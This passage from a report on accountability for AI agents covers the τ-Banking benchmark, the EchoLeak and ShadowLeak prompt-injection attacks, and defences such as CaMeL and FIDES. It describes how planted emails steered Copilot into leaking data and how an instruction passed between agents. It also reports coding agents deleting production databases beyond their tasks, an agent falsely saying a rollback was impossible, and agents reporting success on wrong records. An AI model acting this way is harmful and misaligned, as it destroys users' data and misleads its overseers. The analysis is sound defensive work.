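The bank has 698 documents. Some describe accounts, cards and fees to customers, and others set out internal procedures, such as how to handle a dispute or replace a lost card. The test's 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.52 tool calls each, and the longest takes 33 calls.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and their names, such as `close_bank_account_7392`, include digits that the agent can't guess. If it never finds the right document, it can't perform the operation.

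A second language model plays the customer and follows a script at the important moments. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations, and in only four did the simulated customer make a mistake serious enough to spoil the task. After each attempt, software compares the bank's database with the state it should be in. The agent passes only if the two match, however it words its messages and whatever steps it takes.

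The documents are tidier than a real company's. Language models wrote most of them from a consistent table of products and rules, and the designers tried to avoid accidental contradictions. Some tasks include outdated information. In one, a business owner wants the best checking and savings accounts for her studio, and the choice among the last few candidates depends on current promotions. The document store still holds notices for promotions that ended two days earlier. These are like the shop's outdated FAQ, except that they are dated, so a careful agent can tell which ones still apply.

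### A dispute that blocks a credit limit

In one task, a customer asks the bank to dispute a card transaction and to raise their credit limit. Many agents failed in roughly this way:

1. The agent finds the dispute procedure, unlocks the tool it names and files the dispute.
2. The bank records the dispute as pending.
3. The agent finds the procedure for credit limits and submits the request.
4. The bank rejects the request automatically, because its policy rules out an increase while a dispute is pending.

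Each call was valid and a document supported it, but the agent wrongly handled the two requests in the order the customer made them. To avoid this mistake, it had to read both policies before changing anything.

Shi and colleagues say that the agent must resolve the dispute before it requests a credit-limit increase. But Lim and colleagues, who later ran their own agents on the same tasks, wrote a rule that puts the request first. That order seems more practical if the customer hasn't yet filed the dispute, because the bank needs time to review a new one.

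In another task, the customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on file. A new savings account also requires an existing account at least 14 days old, and closing the checking account would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old one. The agent has to open both new accounts first and explain why to a customer who is scripted to object.

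An auditor would find these errors in the recorded state of the account before each call, not in a faithfulness score.

### Results at launch

The table gives the best success rate on a single attempt in March 2026, according to how the agent got its information.

| Information available | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Claude 4.5 Opus | 2.32% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | 11.86% |
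| Similarity search | GPT-5.2 | 24.74% |
| Files searched with typed commands | GPT-5.2 | 25.52% |
| Only the documents the task requires | Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.69% |

The last row matters most for accountability. The agent had nothing to search for and no irrelevant text to distract it, yet the best model still failed about 60% of the time. Poor retrieval therefore explains only part of the low scores, because agents also acted incorrectly when they had the right documents.

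Shi and colleagues also measured document recall, the share of a task's required documents that reached the agent's prompt at any point. With one similarity search tool, recall ranged from 28% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning to 57% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models used the same search software, so the difference came from how they wrote and revised their queries. Higher recall didn't always lead to more success. When the models searched with typed commands, Opus had 62% recall and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had 46%, but GPT-5.2 passed slightly more tasks.

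Shi and colleagues describe four common types of failure.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient search | About 23% | A customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Products that affect one another | About 14.5% | The agent picks a savings account for its promotional bonus, although another pays more without one |
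| Steps in the wrong order | About 5% | The agent files the dispute before requesting the credit limit |
| Trusting the customer's claims | About 4% | The agent credits a customer who says that a pending dispute has been approved |

Together, these four types account for less than half of the failures (about 46.5%). The shares are rough because Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failure and then grouped the explanations.

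The last type is rare but important, because the conversation can look like good service. The customer says that the bank has approved the dispute, the agent apologises for the delay and applies the credit, and the customer thanks it. But the bank's system had just showed that the dispute was still under review, and the agent could have confirmed this with a single read call.

Grading is all-or-nothing, so an agent that does nothing also fails, as does one that makes eight correct changes and omits a ninth. This is strict, but it suits a customer who needs the whole job done. A failure rate of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the agent harmed 75% of customers.

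### Passing once and passing every time

For a bank that handles the same request thousands of times, a single success is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the probability that a system completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

Here N is the number of tasks and p_i is the chance of success on task i. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

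If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, four successes in a row would occur about 0.4% of the time (0.255⁴), or on less than one of the 97 tasks. The measured pass^4 for GPT-5.2 with typed commands was 9.28%, or nine tasks. With one of the similarity searches, it was 13.40%, or 13 tasks, the highest result at launch when the right documents weren't supplied.

The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. The published scores for k from 1 to 4 allow a more exact breakdown if each agent attempted each task four times, an assumption that fits the percentages exactly.

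| Successes in four attempts | Tasks expected if all were equally hard | GPT-5.2, typed commands | GPT-5.2, similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 59 | 57 |
| 1 | 41 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

Most failures are repeated failures on the same tasks. With typed commands, the agent never passed 59 of the 97 tasks. A deployer could deal with these fairly easily, because a few trial runs would expose them and such requests could then go to an employee.

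The 28 or so tasks in the middle are more troublesome. With typed commands, 63 of the agent's 99 successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once. A bank that tried each task once might approve a procedure that later fails with no change to the software. An investigator who reruns a failed request may see it succeed, but that wouldn't show that the original run was sound.

Repeating each task more times shows how misleading an average success rate can be. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and passed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts and passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5's average was only 14.8 percentage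 points higher, but it passed more than four times as many tasks every time, and those are the tasks a company could safely delegate.

### Scores since launch

Models have improved a good deal since March 2026. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, which developed the test and makes customer-service agents, ranks GPT-5.5 first with 37.4%. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% on 1 December 2026. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 followed within one percentage point, which is less than one task out of 97.

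| Tester | Leading model | pass^1 | pass^4 | How the agent searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | One method per run |
| Sierra | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | Three methods, chosen by the agent |
| Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Sierra gave each model keyword search, similarity search and typed commands together, so some of the gain since launch may come from better tools. The best pass^4 rose by about half, from 13.40% at launch to 20.6%. Sierra says it more than doubled, but that compares 20.6% with the 9.3% scored by the launch configuration with the best pass^1.

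Part of the improvement seems to come from better searching. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and it searched again when a customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency. Weaker models tended to search once at the start and then stick to their plan.

Sierra also found that many models carry out the expected actions correctly but then add one the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a request for a replacement card. A bank can ask a clerk why they filed an extra dispute. When an agent files one, there may be no request or approval to point to, and the bank then has to justify a change that nobody wanted.

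### Who would notice a wrong record

All four assumptions behind rules for advice fail in most of τ-Banking. No employee reviews a tool call before it runs. The customer is the only person in the conversation and can't see the basis for what the agent does, because the agent is instructed not to reveal internal policies. By the time the customer reads the closing message, the account has changed. The agent usually performs the act itself. As a partial exception, some procedures require it to give the customer a tool, which the customer then runs on the agent's instructions.

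The experiment makes up for this by comparing the database with a correct answer worked out in advance, which a real bank doesn't have for a new request. A bank could have an employee work out what should have happened in a sample of finished conversations, but with nearly 19 relevant documents per task this would be slow. Transcripts alone would be a poor substitute. In the tests by Li and colleagues, about 10% of failures on average came from a call that ran successfully but left the records in the wrong state, and in some of these cases the agent still reported success.

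As with the shop's wrong refunds, customers also have little reason to report errors in their favour.

### Finding the faulty step

Even if the bank discovers a wrong record and has the complete log, it still has to find where the run went wrong before it can decide whether to blame the search software, the model, a tool or a badly written policy.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. This accuracy is far too low to support a decision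 about who should pay for a failure.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the question is hard partly because more than one step can reasonably be called decisive. In the credit-limit task, an investigator could say the decisive step was filing the dispute, because a different order would have worked. They could equally choose the earlier point when the agent had read one policy and didn't look for the other. The first answer suggests the tool lacked a check, and the second suggests a weakness in the model.

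Li and colleagues use fixed rules to sort failed runs by what is visible in the log, such as an error that the agent never recovered from or a change that it never attempted. They describe the labels as observable diagnostics and, sensibly, don't claim that these identify a unique cause. A bank can use such labels to decide which part of the system to examine first, but not to settle a dispute with a supplier.

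### Checking a call before it runs

Stopping a bad call may be easier than explaining it afterwards. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) tested a runtime that does this with a ledger and a policy check. The ledger is a structured list of the records the agent has looked up so far. Ordinary code fills it from successful read calls, and the runtime shows it to the model at every turn, so the model doesn't have to search a long conversation for an order's status. The policy check compares every write call with the ledger and either allows the call, sends it back to the model with a reason, or refuses it.

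One of their examples resembles the shop's refund. A customer wants to return a tablet and receive 989.70 dollars on a credit card. The agent looks up the order, proposes the refund to the card and gets the customer's confirmation. But the customer had paid with a gift card, and store policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The check sends the call back with that explanation, the customer reluctantly accepts the gift card, and the second call goes through. The customer's confirmation hadn't prevented the mistake because the customer didn't know the rule either.

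Uddin and colleagues tested the method on simulated airline, retail, telecom and telehealth services, not on τ-Banking. They wrote 28 checks by hand, 12 of them for retail and none for telehealth. The table shows success rates for three models with and without LedgerAgent on the two largest task sets.

| Model | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^4 | Telecom, pass^1 | Telecom, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
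| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% → 70.6% | 24.6% → 41.2% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 71.9% → 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.0% → 67.1% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 50.9% → 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% → 58.1% | 7.0% → 21.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 53.5% → 58.8% |

Retail scores improved throughout. Averaged over all four services, pass^1 rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points and pass^4 by 5.6 to 8.3, so the method helped most with consistency. In telecom, however, pass^1 fell for all three models, possibly because the customer can also change the shared records, which leaves the ledger out of date until the agent reads them again.

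Pass^1 also rose for all three models in telehealth, which had the ledger but no policy checks. This suggests that some of the benefit came from keeping the facts in the model's context rather than from the checks, though the evidence is thin because telehealth had only 20 tasks.

A check also cannot make an agent take an action it has left out. Of the failures that remained with LedgerAgent, 70.3% were missed actions, many of them because the agent gave up on an unusual case or passed the customer to a person. Another 20.4% were calls with wrong arguments. The checks cover only the rules that a developer has written as code, and only the facts that the agent has looked up. Writing the rules as code is little work for a shop with one refund period, but for a bank with 698 documents, somebody would have to choose which rules are worth the work.

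Lim and colleagues used τ-Banking for the comparison of checks mentioned earlier. Their only rule required the agent to verify the customer's identity before any write call. They ran one model once on each task and gave it the right documents.

| Version | Tasks with a write call before verification | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Check on the phase of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% |
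| Check on each write call | 0% (none of 467 write calls) | 49.0% |

The check on write calls didn't measurably reduce success, as the difference between 46.2% and 49.0% is within the noise. The cost per task, however, rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents.

The 4.3% in the first row is not a general rate of violations. Lim and colleagues first measured 32.0% for another model, but that rate fell to 10.4% when a stronger language model played the customer. A bank whose real customers are vaguer or pushier than the simulated ones could see quite different rates, which is a good reason to enforce the rule in code instead of relying on a measured rate.

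Even when the agent complied perfectly on identity, it failed about half of the tasks. A typical task requires eight write calls, and if each had a 90% chance of being right, all eight would be right only 43% of the time. Lim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave agents written instructions on banking procedures. With them, the agents filled in the arguments of their write calls more accurately under all ten combinations of model and search method, but they passed no more tasks overall.

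A bank with this check could prove to a regulator that no account changed before the agent had verified the customer, but not that the changes were the right ones.

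## EchoLeak, where a retrieved email caused data to leave

Every document in τ-Banking came from the simulated bank, so an agent could treat any procedure it found there as the bank's own. An AI office assistant also searches email, which anyone can send. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use a single email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's internal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

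Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a RAG system that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chat messages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account of the attack. An outsider sends the employee an email that reads like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the search component retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model treats part of the email as an instruction and copies confidential material into its answer. The employee's software sends that material to the outsider when it displays the answer.

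Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The email has no effect, though, until the employee uses Copilot and its search retrieves the email. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and any document Copilot had fetched for that employee.

Microsoft's three safeguards against this all failed. One screened incoming text for prompt injections, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a third restricted which sites the employee's browser could contact. Ravia considers screening for prompt injections inherently difficult, because an instruction to a model can look just like a request to the email's recipient. The attacker could also keep the email out of Copilot's listed sources, so the employee would have no sign that a stranger's message had affected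 the answer.

### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public reports, dates the first fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft published its notice on 11 June. Aim Security released the details only after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes they also had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

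No one has reported that EchoLeak harmed a customer. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notice, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Both statements rely on Microsoft, which built and ran the product. Outsiders have few ways to check them because Copilot is an exclusively hosted service, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database.

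Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. The case was a demonstration by researchers, and nobody has identified a real victim.

### Similar flaws before and since

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related flaw in Copilot, in which a phishing email led it to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak required no click, which removed a suspicious employee's last chance to stop the leak.

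A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the feature leak private messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request carrying the messages came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of victims.

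Microsoft has disclosed at least two more information leaks in Copilot with 2026 CVE numbers. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a "command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, which is close to the wording for EchoLeak, but it doesn't specify whether the injected command arrived by email. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another leak, which requires no action from customers. The 2025 repair evidently did not end information leaks from Copilot, though these notices are too brief to establish that the cause was the same.

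### The confused deputy

A language model receives instructions and data together as text in a single context, whereas a conventional program keeps its instructions in code and treats an email as data. In EchoLeak, that context held the employee's question, internal documents and a stranger's email, and the model could not reliably distinguish which of them it should follow.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. It had permission to write to a company's billing file, and it let users choose where to save some of its output. A user who chose the billing file could make the compiler overwrite records that the user had no right to change.

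Ravia makes a similar comparison with programs that run with their owner's permissions no matter who starts them. An outsider couldn't open the company's files or put a question to Copilot. The email made both possible because Copilot acted on it with the employee's access. An ordinary permission check wouldn't have stopped this, because the employee was allowed to open every document involved.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison's blog post about the finders' report, blames a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This is a useful test for deployers because removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. But an assistant that reads a person's email and files already has the first two.

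### Who did it

EchoLeak is a difficult case for rules about advice because Copilot appeared to be giving advice. It wrote an answer for an employee to read and, according to Reddy and Gujral, couldn't send email by itself. But the data left as the answer appeared on the screen, before the employee could have read it. If external effects include disclosure, as *PROVISO* proposes, then displaying the answer was an action.

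In a real attack, the leak would have had several causes. The outsider would have written the instruction, the model would have composed an answer that followed it, and the software that displayed the answer would have sent the data.

Nobody authorised the transfer. The employee authorised Copilot to search some documents and answer a question, and the employer authorised it to use the employee's access. These permissions were broad enough for the attack to succeed, but they didn't cover sending a confidential file to a stranger.

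Only Microsoft could review what the assistant did. The employee saw an answer without its real source, and the employer had no setting to change. Microsoft designed the search and the filters, and could repair them for every customer. A forum in Bovens's sense should therefore question Microsoft first, even if a criminal had carried out the attack. The attacker would be guilty of theft, but could not explain why the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

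### Separating the plan from the text

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the defences against prompt injection into three groups. Developers can train the model to resist planted instructions, clean or mark untrusted text before the model receives it, or enforce limits in the software around the model. The first two generally depend on a model behaving as intended, so they reduce the risk but don't guarantee protection. For example, Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey it, but the model could still ignore the tags.

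CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, belongs to the third group. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts.

- The *planner* is a language model that receives the user's request but never the contents of emails or files. It writes a short program of tool calls.
- The *reader* is a second model, which extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools. The planner can restrict its output to a certain type, such as an email address.
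- The *interpreter* is ordinary code that runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and passes these labels on to anything calculated from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments and their labels against a policy.

LAAF, the framework for reviewed text, uses provenance to connect a claim to a passage, while CaMeL uses it to decide whether a tool may receive a particular argument.

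### One request through CaMeL

Suppose an employee called Ana writes, "Send the budget to the address Bob gave in Monday's meeting notes." (This example and its policy are invented.) The planner writes:

```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The planner has now fixed the steps without seeing the notes. The interpreter runs the program and labels the values.

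| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that outside consultants can edit | Ana, Bob, the consultants |
| `address` | The notes, through the reader | Ana, Bob, the consultants |
| `budget` | The finance folder | Ana, Bob, Carol |

The company's policy allows the system to email a file if Ana typed the address herself, or if the person at that address already has permission to read the file. Here the address came from the notes, so the interpreter must check that the person at that address may read the budget before it allows the email.

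| The notes contain | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob's work address | The system sends the budget |
| An added instruction to forward other files | No effect on the plan, which has no such step |
| A consultant's address in place of Bob's | Blocked, because the consultant may not read the budget |
| Bob's personal address, which the company doesn't recognise | Blocked, although Ana's request was honest |
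| Carol's address in place of Bob's | The system sends the budget to the wrong colleague |

The second and third rows show the two kinds of attack that CaMeL addresses. Separating the planner from the notes stops a stranger from adding a step, but the interpreter needs the labels and the policy to stop a stranger from changing a value inside a legitimate step.

The last two rows are opposite failures. A stricter policy that accepted only addresses Ana typed would keep the budget from going to Carol, but it would also reject the correct address in the first row, so the system could not do what Ana asked.

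In its existing form, CaMeL might not have stopped EchoLeak. The reader would still have received the stranger's email together with internal documents, and could have written the harmful answer. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL checks what goes into a tool but not the system's final answer to the user. In EchoLeak, that answer caused the leak. To prevent this, the developers would have had to treat displaying an answer as a tool call, with its own policy on outside links and content.

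### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They plant instructions in the data that tools return, then measure how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent still completes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a much larger loss of performance. In its tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of tasks when there were no attacks, less than half the rate of an undefended agent. Those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and CaMeL depends heavily on the planner's ability to write a correct program.

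Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both versions blocked another 17, all of them legitimate requests. On 22 tasks, neither version blocked the plan, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. Better models should reduce those 22 failures but won't necessarily reduce the 17 refusals, because the policies cause them.

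Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Their reference for that figure leads to a different paper, so it deserves little weight.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with its policies on and off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but suffered what the paper calls a "utility collapse". With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, probably because these attacks changed the data inside a legitimate plan, which separation alone doesn't prevent. Much of CaMeL's protection therefore comes from the same policies that make it refuse legitimate tasks.

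The paper also examines the two successful injections recorded in CaMeL's evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the planted text in the quotation as a successful attack, which is a quirk of its scoring. In the other, the agent followed a document's instructions for a payment, a type of attack that CaMeL's designers exclude from the threats it is meant to handle.

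That payment is a harder problem because a user who tells an agent to read a file and do what it says has given the file's author authority over the agent. Software can record that an instruction came from the file, but it can't tell from this which instructions the user would have accepted. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separate systems fail on much the same remaining cases, and reasonably treats those cases as a limit of source tracking in general.

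### FIDES and its labels

In May 2025, the month Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, researchers at the company published a defence called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. A confidentiality label lists who may read it, and an integrity label records who could have written it. When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels follow these rules:

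$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

Only people who may read both parts may read the combination, and anyone who could write either part may have influenced it.

Applying the rules to EchoLeak shows where the fault lies. Suppose only employees may read or write an internal document, while the outsider wrote the email and so can read it too. An answer based on both is confidential, because the outsider may not read the document, and untrusted, because the outsider may have influenced it. A system that tracked these labels could refuse to let the answer cause any contact with an outside address, whatever the email said.

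FIDES normally applies its policies just before tool calls and assumes that answers to the user are harmless. This assumption does not hold for EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues say that developers can also check the answers when the assumption is wrong.

Costa and colleagues discuss two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data led to it. The second allows the system to send information only to people permitted to read it. The first policy can be relaxed for particular arguments, so that a message must go to a trusted recipient but may contain untrusted text, such as a summary of a web page. Without this exception, an assistant could never send such text and would be of little use in an office.

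FIDES is also meant to avoid CaMeL's loss of usefulness. The planner receives tool results directly unless they are more confidential or less trusted than what it has already read. In that case, the software replaces each result with a name, such as `email_1`, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs a fact from the hidden text, a second model can return it in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold a new instruction, so a policy may accept it even if it would reject a paragraph.

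With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policies, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%, and practical attacks got through. As in the later reruns of CaMeL, the design makes good policies possible but doesn't replace them.

The labels track data that the system copies or combines, but not what an observer can infer from its behaviour. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget is above a certain amount, receiving the email tells the supplier something about the budget, even if the text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something confidential. Tallam and Miller describe the same weakness in CaMeL,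 where an observer might learn a secret number by counting how often the system repeats a harmless call.

### Later work in 2026

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, as it happens. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any call runs. It converts the planner's program into a map of every route the program could take, then uses a standard verification tool to check that every route follows rules about order, such as "obtain approval before disconnecting a computer". If a route breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that route to the planner as an example and prompts it for a new plan.

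A bank could use such a rule in the τ-Banking task where a pending dispute blocks a higher credit limit. The software would reject actions taken in the wrong order before anything changed in the account, but only if someone at the bank had noticed the conflict and written the rule.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, they deliberately chose six of the rules to be ones CaMeL can't express, which weakens this evidence. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks made during the run, because it fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, and some facts, such as who currently has access to a shared file, are unknown until the plan runs.

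Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent passes work to others. They set up three agents with CaMeL but without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent read the database and the second wrote the summary, and both correctly handled the text as untrusted data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. The third agent obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

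Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system still leaked the data because the label was lost when the text passed between agents. To prevent this, multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. In the researchers' extension of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

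The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, and multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the stronger models. For most deployers, giving each agent its own CaMeL would be the larger improvement. But a benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew how a company's agents were connected could target the gap between them.

*AgentSys* and *The LLMbda Calculus* each report a newer design that keeps an agent nearly as useful as an undefended one while blocking most attacks. If independent tests confirm this, the main practical objection to CaMeL will be much weaker.

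### Policies and false content

In CaMeL, someone has to write a separate policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They work for a security company and propose a simpler scheme based on risk. The system would read public or openly shared data after a basic check, ask for confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments, external email and anything irreversible. When confirmations are frequent, some people click "yes" without reading them.

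CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is safe. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text goes directly to the planner with the employee's full authority.

Even when the policies are sound, an authorised action can use false content. If a consultant changes a figure in Monday's notes and Ana asks for a summary for Bob, the system will send Bob the wrong figure and every check will pass. Tallam and Miller give a related example, in which a stranger plants an instruction. The software blocks the tool call, but the summary repeats the instruction and an employee who reads it carries it out, so the stranger gets the same result.

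The shop's mistaken refund would probably pass too. The outdated FAQ came from the shop's own document store, so it would be labelled "trusted". The customer named her own order, and the amount matched what she had paid. Source tracking can protect the shop from a false refund policy that a stranger plants in an email, but not from an outdated policy that an employee forgot to delete.

The main gain for accountability is that the reason for each call becomes easier to examine. If the system sends Ana's budget to Carol, the company could see from a saved record of the labels and the policy that the address came from the notes and that the policy allowed the call because Carol could already read the file. The company could then ask the policy's author whether permission to read a file should be enough to allow sending it to someone.

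## A coding agent that deleted production data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No attacker has been reported, whereas EchoLeak depended on an email from a stranger.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway one command to delete a storage volume, which Railway carried out at once. Crane's account is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand, since Railway presumably saw only the command.

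| Stage | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging, the copy of the system used for testing | Crane |
| What the agent read | A credential mismatch, then a file unrelated to the task, which contained a token | Crane |
| What it inferred | That deleting a volume would fix the mismatch and affect only staging | Crane for the fix; only the agent's later explanation for "only staging" |
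| Credential | A token made for managing web domains, with access to the whole Railway account | Crane on its purpose, Abdelwahab on its reach |
| Call | One `volumeDelete` command | Both |
| Loss | The production database, which customers were using, and the backups attached to it | Crane; Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable |
| Recovery | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the data | Both, each for their own part |

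Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

The deleted data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that the data was back, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which seems to describe the same deletion, says the backups could not be recovered. Crane believed that at first, but both companies have since contradicted it.

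### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a written confession, and much of the press coverage opened with the agent's reply.

The model generated this reply afterwards, in answer to a question that implied fault, so it is weak evidence of the cause, as any such rationale would be. The rule it quotes also does not quite fit the incident, because the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

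In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, and the agent later wrote that it had panicked. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

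The log of the PocketOS session, including the files the agent opened and the text it wrote before the deletion call, would be better evidence of the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the public account does not reconstruct or audit the instructions that reached the agent. Nothing published so far rules out an old setup note that recommended deleting the volume, which would change how the incident should be understood.

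### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it said |
|---|---|---|
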